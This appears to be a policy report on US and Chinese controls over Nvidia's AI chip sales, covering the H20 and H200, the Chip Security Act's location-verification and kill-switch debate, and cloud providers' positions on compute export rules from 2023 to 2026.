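Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*). Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China" for orders that never came (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*).

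### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the arithmetic speed of the H20. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

This time the government collected its payment as a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the licences require an inspection in the United States before they go to China, so the chips incur the tariff when they enter the United States. A tax on imports avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement. Nvidia (2026) said in a securities filing that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

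Nvidia was willing to give up roughly a third of its gross profit on each sale for access, assuming the tariff applies to the full selling price. Its gross margin is about 75%, so a $100 sale normally leaves $75 after the cost of making the product. The tariff takes $25 of that and leaves $50. Nvidia gives up less if customs officers value the chips below their selling price.

By the same calculation, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million, compared with about $1 million for location servers, based on IAPS's estimates. A chipmaker that accepts such a tariff would be unlikely to reject a location check because of its engineering cost.

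Nvidia's H200 sales to China started slowly, after the company had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments. The first shipments made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

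Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said on 17 November 2026 that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that the United States had issued new export rules the previous day. Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

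### Beijing's restrictions

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. That autumn customs officers stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports, and officials told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

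China's antitrust regulator also made a preliminary finding against Nvidia. China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox on conditions, and the regulator found that Nvidia broke them by complying with US export controls and supplying degraded products, according to Game Industry Library (2026). China could use a similar argument against a company that added a governance feature because US law required it.

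Chinese customs officials blocked the H200 in January 2026, but the government approved purchases by several large companies later that month. ByteDance and Tencent did not receive their first chips until August, under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

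By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Even at $10,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $6 billion, but Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China over the two quarters. Nvidia may not have counted many of the chips as sold, some may have come through other channels, or the estimate may be too high.

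### Huawei and other domestic suppliers

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI accelerators. Its Ascend 910C is slower than Nvidia's H200, so Huawei links more chips together in each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, whereas Nvidia's comparable system of the time joined 72. This uses more electricity for the same work. In September 2025 Huawei published plans to release new Ascend chips every year until 2028.

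Smaller suppliers have grown too. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million). That is still a small fraction of Nvidia's China revenue. US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also limit how much all Chinese suppliers can produce. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

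Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. James thought the H200 had arrived too late to win back the market from domestic chips. But judging by prices, Chinese suppliers do not seem to have met demand. AsiaOne reported that by October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times its price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

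### Why Nvidia lost its Chinese sales

US law bars Nvidia from selling its best accelerators, such as the Blackwell B300, to China. It also caused the collapse of H20 sales between April and July 2025. H20 sales stayed close to zero even after Washington agreed to license the chip again, but by then the main obstacles were Chinese policy and Chinese competitors.

Chinese officials may have acted partly out of fear of hidden controls. The internet regulator cited American proposals to track chips, and keeping foreign hardware out of state-funded data centres is a natural precaution against surveillance or sabotage. Officials may also have used the accusation to bargain with Washington or to justify favouring domestic suppliers.

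China's approvals look more like industrial policy than a response to fears of backdoors, because they seem to have admitted foreign chips where domestic ones were weakest. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should favour Chinese processors for running them. Training is where the H200's advantage over Chinese chips matters most. A backdoor would be at least as dangerous in training as in running models, because chips used for training hold a developer's most valuable unreleased work.

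Chinese companies have shown little sign of distrusting Nvidia's hardware. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). They placed these orders after their government had publicly accused Nvidia of building backdoors. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million cards. These figures probably overstate demand, because customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, but companies that seriously feared Nvidia's hardware would be unlikely to order this much of it.

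Fear of hidden controls therefore looks like a minor factor for Chinese companies. Its influence on the government is impossible to measure, partly because the causes are connected. US bans gave Beijing a strong reason to support domestic chipmakers, whatever it believed about backdoors. Officials who worry about "dependence" may fear that Washington could stop new shipments or that it could disable chips already in China, and both fears lead to the same policy of buying from Huawei.

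### Would governance features lose the Chinese market?

A location check would not cost Nvidia any legal sales in China of accelerators it is barred from selling there, such as the B300. It might annoy Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, but Nvidia earns nothing legitimate from them. A check could hurt H200 sales in China if they resumed, though these were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at their recent peak.

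Export-compliant products such as the RTX PRO 5500 are a larger business. They might not need a governance feature if lawmakers confined the requirement to the most advanced accelerators. Nvidia also can't make enough of them. One of BNN Bloomberg's sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of the cards they requested, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the share at 1%. If the orders are genuine, Nvidia could lose most of them and still sell every card it can produce.

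Nvidia has a stronger argument if Beijing would restrict all Nvidia products in response to a feature on one of them. H20 sales were less than $5 billion of the company's $19.7 billion China revenue in fiscal 2026, which leaves about $15 billion, or 7% of total revenue, from other products. That is a rough upper limit on what such a ban would have cost Nvidia that year, since some customers in China resell abroad. China's action over the RTX Pro 6000D shows it is willing to block products that US rules allow.

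Nvidia may also care more about future sales than current ones. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift, which would be roughly 11% of Nvidia's annualized revenue in late 2026. To earn that much, Nvidia would need both governments to open the market, win customers back from Huawei and have enough chips to sell. A governance feature might help persuade Washington, but the H200 shows that American permission is not enough. This weakens the proposal to reward chipmakers for such features with access to China, because that access also requires Beijing's approval.

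### Buyers in the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia

Distrust could cost Nvidia more in countries where it can sell its best chips, but its accounts do not show how much. In fiscal 2026 customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $4.3 billion, or 2% of revenue, but that figure leaves out the many foreign buyers that get their accelerators through Taiwanese assemblers or American companies. Nvidia's sales to AI cloud, industrial and enterprise customers, a category that includes American companies, more than doubled from a year earlier to $40.3 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia credited part of the growth to "sovereign customers", meaning national AI projects.

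Gulf buyers have already accepted conditions in return for US investment and chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A location check would add little to what such buyers have already conceded, and it could speed up their next export licence.

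India has more reason to worry about remote disabling. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. The dispute did not involve chips, but it showed Indian companies that a foreign supplier could cut off technology they had paid for. A supplier could do the same to chips through an expiring operating licence, but not through a location check.

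Governments in Southeast Asia have mainly faced pressure to stop the diversion of chips. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Data-centre operators there could use location records to show that they still had their chips, which could help their country avoid tighter US controls. Operators with Chinese clients might lose business if those clients objected to location checks.

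None of these buyers has an easy substitute for Nvidia. AMD is also American, and a US mandate would presumably cover both companies. Huawei has offered accelerators in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but it has had few to spare because Chinese customers want more than it can make. If its production grows enough to meet Chinese demand, foreign buyers who dislike American governance features will be able to buy from Huawei instead.

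## Nvidia's rejection of kill switches and backdoors, 2025

In the summer of 2025, American lawmakers wanted location checks on exported AI chips, while Chinese regulators suspected that Nvidia's chips already had them. Nvidia replied to both on 5 August with a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He rejected kill switches and backdoors outright but did not mention location verification, the only chip feature the lawmakers' bill would have required in its first stage.

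### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, originally wanted more than location checks. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 5 May 2025) reports that he wanted chips to show that they were where their export licences allowed, and to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up. The second aim amounts to a kill switch. Reuters noted that it would be harder to build, but Foster thought it was time to discuss both with chipmakers.

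Only the location checks became a firm requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical House version a week later with Foster as a co-leader, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose two requirements:

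- Every covered chip, or computer containing one, must have a mechanism that verifies its location before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
- Anyone with an export licence must promptly tell BIS about credible information that a product is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been the target of tampering.

The bill covered the accelerator classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and two related categories. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, but it had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. In practice, this favored software, because new chips take years to develop.

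The bill left more intrusive features for a second stage. Within a year the department would assess what other features chips should have, including ways to verify their workloads and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It would have to weigh the costs, including the risk of new vulnerabilities. If it judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two more years, without another vote in Congress.

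Neither version used the term "kill switch". But disabling a smuggled chip is one way to modify its functionality, so the department could have used the second stage to require a kill switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) correctly reported that the bill would not mandate one. It added that some policy experts feared a location requirement would lead to more intrusive controls, which was a reasonable fear given the bill's second stage.

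In return, the bill offered chipmakers little more than the possibility of easier exports. Its opening section said that security mechanisms might allow "increased flexibility in export controls". The department's annual reports would have recommended ways to relax the rules for chips with such mechanisms, but nobody would have had to act on the recommendations.

### From Huang's denial to the Chinese summons

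On 17 May, two days after the House bill appeared, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and that customers monitored themselves because they wanted to keep buying (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*).

The weight of the systems is weak evidence against smuggling, because smugglers can send servers as ordinary freight and do not need the newest models. Prosecutors in Singapore had already charged three people with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had also said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. If so, it would have little evidence of diversion even if diversion were common. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety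 Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The recommendation did not commit anyone to a mandate and did not cover disabling chips.

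About a week later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Even if the technology was mature, that would not show it was in the H20, and the CAC offered no evidence that the chip contained either function. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

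A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

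The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales to China again. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

### Reber's arguments and the replies

Nvidia published Reber's post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The same day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Bloomberg Television that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking. Lee, Amin and Lun report in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* that he had not personally spoken to Nvidia or AMD about it.

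Reber's main technical argument was that a control fixed in hardware creates a single point of failure, while good security relies on several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors, governments and industry rushed to remove them, and Reber saw no sense in adding a flaw on purpose. He also listed uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

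This is a strong argument against remote disabling, because anyone who stole the authority to switch chips off could stop large numbers of them at once. Stealing Nvidia's firmware signing key would be less useful, because the thief would still have to get new firmware onto each chip. The list of devices is less persuasive, because most of them probably use chips that the bill would not have covered.

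The argument has less force against location verification, although some critics applied it there too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that location checks could compromise the systems that chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that signal timing can use the authenticated channels that Nvidia's attestation services already use. The check would run separately from the customer's work and could not change the chip's performance. It would need new software, which could contain bugs, but a bug in a program that answers timing requests is less dangerous than a command designed to stop the chip.

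Reber's second argument drew on the history of the Clipper chip, which he described as a government backdoor that created central weak points and undermined users' confidence. He also wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. But the flaw that Matt Blaze found helped users shut the government out, so the case raises a problem of enforcement as well as safety. Determined users may defeat a control they dislike, including a location check or a kill switch.

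The bill's supporters say the comparison with Clipper fails for location verification because timing checks need no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data, and companies would run them openly. The point about data is the strongest, because Clipper's whole purpose was access to private calls. Signal timing does not need new hardware, but the bill also allowed hardware mechanisms. On company control, the Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. This leaves out the Commerce Department's powers under the bill to verify locations itself, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information.

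Reber also rejected the comparison with phone features such as "find my phone" and "remote wipe", writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That comparison is relevant to both locating and disabling chips, because one feature locates a phone and the other erases it. Reber likened a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

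Supporters quoted Reber's sentence back at Nvidia, arguing that location software would be transparent and under the chip owner's control. It would be transparent, but the bill would make it mandatory. Someone who has bought a smuggled accelerator would switch the software off to keep the chip hidden, unlike a phone's owner, who wants a stolen phone to be found. A check that users can refuse would still help enforcement somewhat, because officials would have a reason to visit when a chip stopped replying.

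The argument about trust in American technology also applies to both features, since foreign buyers cannot easily inspect the firmware. The Action Fund quotes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warning that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". The Action Fund replies that broad export bans also push customers towards other suppliers, and that buyers who can show where their chips are could receive more of them. The second claim is plausible for Gulf buyers, who have accepted stricter conditions, but the bill did not guarantee anyone an easier licence.

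Supporters add that data-centre operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal when a company is training a model, and that Nvidia promotes this monitoring. But customers also care who receives the data, and a company may collect readings for its own engineers that it would refuse to send to a foreign government.

Reber said Nvidia did support "open, transparent software" for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and prompt security fixes, with the user's knowledge and consent. This position is compatible with location verification but rules out a hidden or compulsory way to disable chips. The bill's supporters could accept most of it, since they were asking for much the same kind of software. They quote Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop", and point to working prototypes on the H100.

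They are too optimistic about precision, claiming that signal timing can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 km. By the fibre-speed bound of 100*t* km, a single server could confirm that distance only if the round trip took at most

*t* = 80 / 100 = 0.8 ms.

That requires a nearby server and almost no delay in the network or the chip. Several servers can narrow the area, but only if they also reply quickly. Tim Fist, by then at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that he expected chips to be located roughly to the country. He thought that was enough to separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that BIS should investigate.

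### Whether the bill forbade kill switches

In reply to Nvidia's slogan, the Action Fund said the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. When Reber wrote his post, neither the Senate nor the House text of the bill had such a clause. Tang reported on 1 August that the bill had not moved since its introduction.

The wording the group quotes appears in a draft substitute for U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July. Under its last clause, nothing in the act directed the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or undermine its cybersecurity. This was weaker than a ban, since the Secretary could still have tried to require a kill switch under other export powers, and a chipmaker could have added one voluntarily. But a company fighting such a requirement in court could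 have cited the clause as evidence of what Congress intended.

The draft also met several of the industry's other objections. It extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year and specified that the act did not require hardware-based location checks. Companies could use on-site audits instead of signal timing, which would suit data centres that keep their machines offline. American operators with secure control of their chips could certify that they still had them all. The department could offer faster licence processing for chips with better security mechanisms, a more specific reward than anything in the original bill.

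One provision let the department apply US export rules to comparable foreign chips if necessary, using a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. The department could also waive the act's requirements if enough foreign chips remained on the market to undermine the act. This partly addressed the fear that customers would leave for suppliers outside American law, although a chipmaker would have had to rely on officials to act before it lost too many customers.

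In August 2025, Nvidia had to plan for both an introduced bill that left open the possibility of kill switches and a draft that mostly ruled them out. Congress was still revising the bill in 2026.

### One statement for Washington and Beijing

Reber said that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He was answering the Chinese government, which had asked five days earlier whether the H20 contained them, and advising US officials and lawmakers, who were still deciding what to require, not to mandate them.

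Nvidia would have found it much harder to write a statement about location verification. Welcoming location checks to please Washington would have confirmed what the CAC suspected. If it had promised Beijing never to add them, it would have annoyed an administration whose permission it needed to sell the H20, and it might have had to break the promise under an American law. By discussing only kill switches and backdoors, which few people defended, it could tell both governments the same thing. It had a lot of money at stake. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if the H20 sales had not stopped.

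Reber did not say whether Nvidia would build a location check that it disclosed to customers and ran with their consent, or whether it would accept a law requiring one. He also did not say whether Nvidia would keep supplying customers who refused the check, or whether Nvidia, the customer or BIS would see the results. He did not mention smuggling either. Because his statement was narrow, Nvidia could later offer Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, without contradicting him.

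### Hidden trackers in server shipments

Eight days after Reber's post, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. According to the report, which The Citizen published as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, the authorities did this only with shipments under investigation. People in the supply chain described trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contain Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

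BIS is typically involved in installing the trackers, and Homeland Security and the FBI may take part. Agents sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. If a company isn't itself under investigation, agents may tell it about the tracker, but they can also install one without its knowledge. Customs officers used this method as early as 1985, when they hid a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment.

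Nvidia declined to comment. The trackers were not evidence against Reber's statement, since nobody reported finding one in a chip. They did show that foreign buyers of American servers already faced some risk of covert tracking, even without a Chip Security Act. A buyer has more reason to resent a hidden device than a check the vendor has disclosed, and the chipmaker's reputation may suffer although it had no say in the decision.

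Trackers can't replace location verification, because they help only with shipments that officials already suspect, and smugglers look for them. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. In an American criminal case that August, an affidavit quoted a message telling one defendant to check carefully for trackers on servers containing Nvidia's H200. A smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away and keep a working server. Removing a location check from signed firmware is harder, though a smuggler can keep the chip offline.

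### How Chinese officials and media used the proposals

On 21 July, before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that manufacturers might build backdoors into foreign chips and use them to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips. The CAC then cited the American proposals in its case against a specific product.

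A commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" followed within a day. One of the younger commentators at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had written it for a WeChat account, with a video, in a chatty style meant to spread online. News outlets around the world attributed it to the newspaper itself, which would have made it a serious signal from the leadership, but China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that it had never appeared there. The pressure on Nvidia was official, but less formal than most reports implied.

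On 10 August a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and told consumers they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The last two complaints are unrelated to backdoors, which suggests the account mainly wanted to discourage people from buying the chip. The same week, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had been sending companies notices discouraging its use.

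The most detailed case came from the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the *People's Daily*. In *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to put backdoors in chips"), Ma and Wu (2025) cited the bill and then Foster's idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting. They attributed the idea to Foster but did not mention that it was not in the bill. They also quoted Reber's passage on Clipper as proof that American intelligence agencies had demanded backdoors before, whereas Nvidia had used the example to argue that nobody should repeat the mistake.

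Some of their evidence was weak, such as a hidden setting that Russian researchers found in Intel processors in 2017. By the article's own account, that setting turns off a small management controller, not the processor itself. A researcher at a Beijing university made the sounder point that Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and its firmware and key drivers closed, so outsiders cannot quickly check its denial. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that intelligence agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's cooperation. If he is right, even an honest denial from Nvidia would not rule out a backdoor.

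In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Durdu sided with Nvidia against Washington. Durdu cited Reber's warning about trust and argued that the hidden shipping trackers showed officials could enforce export rules without putting surveillance into chips. The American proposals hurt Nvidia's standing with Chinese officials before the company had built any of the features, and its refusal to build kill switches did not restore that standing.

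## Cloud providers' positions on compute rules, 2023 to 2026

Cloud companies are the largest buyers of accelerators, and they rent much of that capacity to others. They have disagreed about US rules on who may buy or rent computing power, and each company's position has mostly matched its business interests. Foreign neoclouds have the most to lose from these rules. American hyperscalers have objected to rules that could lose them foreign customers, but some have supported a rule that would burden chip exporters.

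### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers and storage to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack, and quickly moving to new ones. Providers usually asked new customers only for an email address and a means of payment.

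The proposal drew on two presidential orders. Trump's January 2021 order was the basis for the identity checks and for powers to restrict or block accounts used by hackers or by customers in a country where such abuse was common. Because of Biden's October 2023 order, providers would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers too.

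The Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on its proposed rule (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*). Amazon Web Services argued that the rule could push customers towards foreign clouds or less secure machines of their own (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from several trade associations, said that reporting on large models would "undermine trust in U.S. IaaS providers", where IaaS (infrastructure as a service) means rented computing. CCIA's members include Amazon and Google.

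Chipmakers make the same argument about governance features, but it was stronger for cloud providers. A customer who disliked the checks could rent the same Nvidia chips from a European or Asian company that the rule did not cover, while a customer who dislikes a feature in the chip itself has to find a different chip.

In its filing, Microsoft asked the department to narrow the rule by dropping "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and concentrating on the information most likely to help, according to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. Microsoft had proposed a year earlier that cloud companies should know who their customers were, so it would have been hard for it to oppose the idea outright.

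Smaller companies had more reason to worry about the cost. The i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure businesses, called the proposal costly and disruptive. The department offered an exemption to any provider that could show it followed good practices against abuse, but a large company with a security team would have qualified more easily.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the basis for the reports on AI training. His own 2021 order stayed in force.

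### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy accelerators with few limits, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely shut out. Everyone else was in Tier Two, where each country had a basic allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allowance came to

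790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

A cloud company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a status that exempted its data centres from these allowances. In return, it had to meet security standards, keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier One countries, and put no more than 7% in any one Tier Two country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's basic allowance. Companies based in Tier Two countries could also apply for larger allowances, but had to apply separately for each country.

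Nvidia objected on the day of the announcement, calling the rule misguided and saying officials had drafted it in secret. Each cap reduced the number of chips Nvidia could sell, no matter who operated them.

Oracle had objected even earlier. On 5 January Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote that the coming rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle had less to gain than its larger rivals from a percentage limit, because a company with a smaller total fleet reaches 7% in one country sooner. Three months earlier, it had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

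Microsoft at first accepted the rule. In January its president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could meet the security standards and still serve customers around the world. By 27 February he was asking the Trump administration to change the rule. GeekWire quotes him complaining that it put important allies in Tier Two and limited how far American companies could expand there. His examples included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, all places where large American technology companies have data centres. He predicted that such countries would turn to China, and in Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) he warned of a "strategic misstep".

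GZERO Media's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?* describes Microsoft as joining a "growing revolt" by technology companies. But Smith's two statements are compatible. Microsoft could meet the security standards, and the rule would have hurt many of its competitors more, but the company still had reasons to oppose it. Microsoft had to sell cloud services to governments that had just learned they were in the second tier, and its new data centres in those countries would have counted towards the 7% limit. Lobbying was also more likely to succeed under an administration that had not written the rule.

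Google made a similar complaint in March 2025, in its comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. It supported the aim of protecting national security but said the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Amazon's own view is less clear. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, asked the Commerce Department to review the rule, but that request does not show what Amazon would have accepted.

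Anthropic, an AI developer that rents computing power from Amazon and Google, backed the rule in April 2025 and wanted tighter limits on small purchases that needed no licence. It trained its models mainly on computers in the United States, so a cap on exports would have had little effect on it and might have left more chips for its suppliers.

Smith repeated Microsoft's case at a Senate hearing on 8 May. Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* (2025), published that day, called for export controls that would protect national security while assuring other countries of "reliable and sustained access" to American AI. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

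### The GAIN AI Act of 2025

The cloud companies and Nvidia had both opposed the diffusion rule, but they split over the next proposal, the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have required sellers to certify, before exporting advanced chips to China or another country under an arms embargo, that American customers had been given the first chance to buy them and that the foreign customer was not being offered better terms.

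Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly supported the bill and that staff at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate aides they supported it too. Google had not taken a position.

Microsoft and Amazon had good commercial reasons to support the bill. They buy huge numbers of accelerators and could not get enough of them in 2025. A right to buy first would have helped them get chips sooner. It would not have cost them any export sales, because they rent out computing power and do not sell Nvidia's chips to China. The Senate's version would also have exempted trusted American companies from export licences if they met security and ownership conditions, making it easier for Microsoft and Amazon to equip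 their data centres abroad.

Nvidia might have sold the same number of chips either way, since American customers would have bought them. But it would have had less choice about whom to supply and depended more on a few very large customers, several of which design their own accelerators. The certificates would also have delayed any sale to China, a market Nvidia was trying to reopen.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. White House officials and Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final bill in December. A year later Nvidia said it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That statement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to the act only if the company supported the principle but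 not a law to enforce it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia B300 could legally rent one in Malaysia, because export controls applied to the hardware and not to renting time on it. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

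BIS had considered closing this gap in 2023. BSA, a software trade group, reminded it of the earlier advice and pointed out that companies commit to buildings and supply contracts long in advance. Microsoft opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' remote access but recommended cybersecurity requirements for every provider of AI infrastructure, according to Weber's *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers* (2024). That plan would have let Microsoft keep its Chinese customers and required any competitor with weaker security to spend money improving it.

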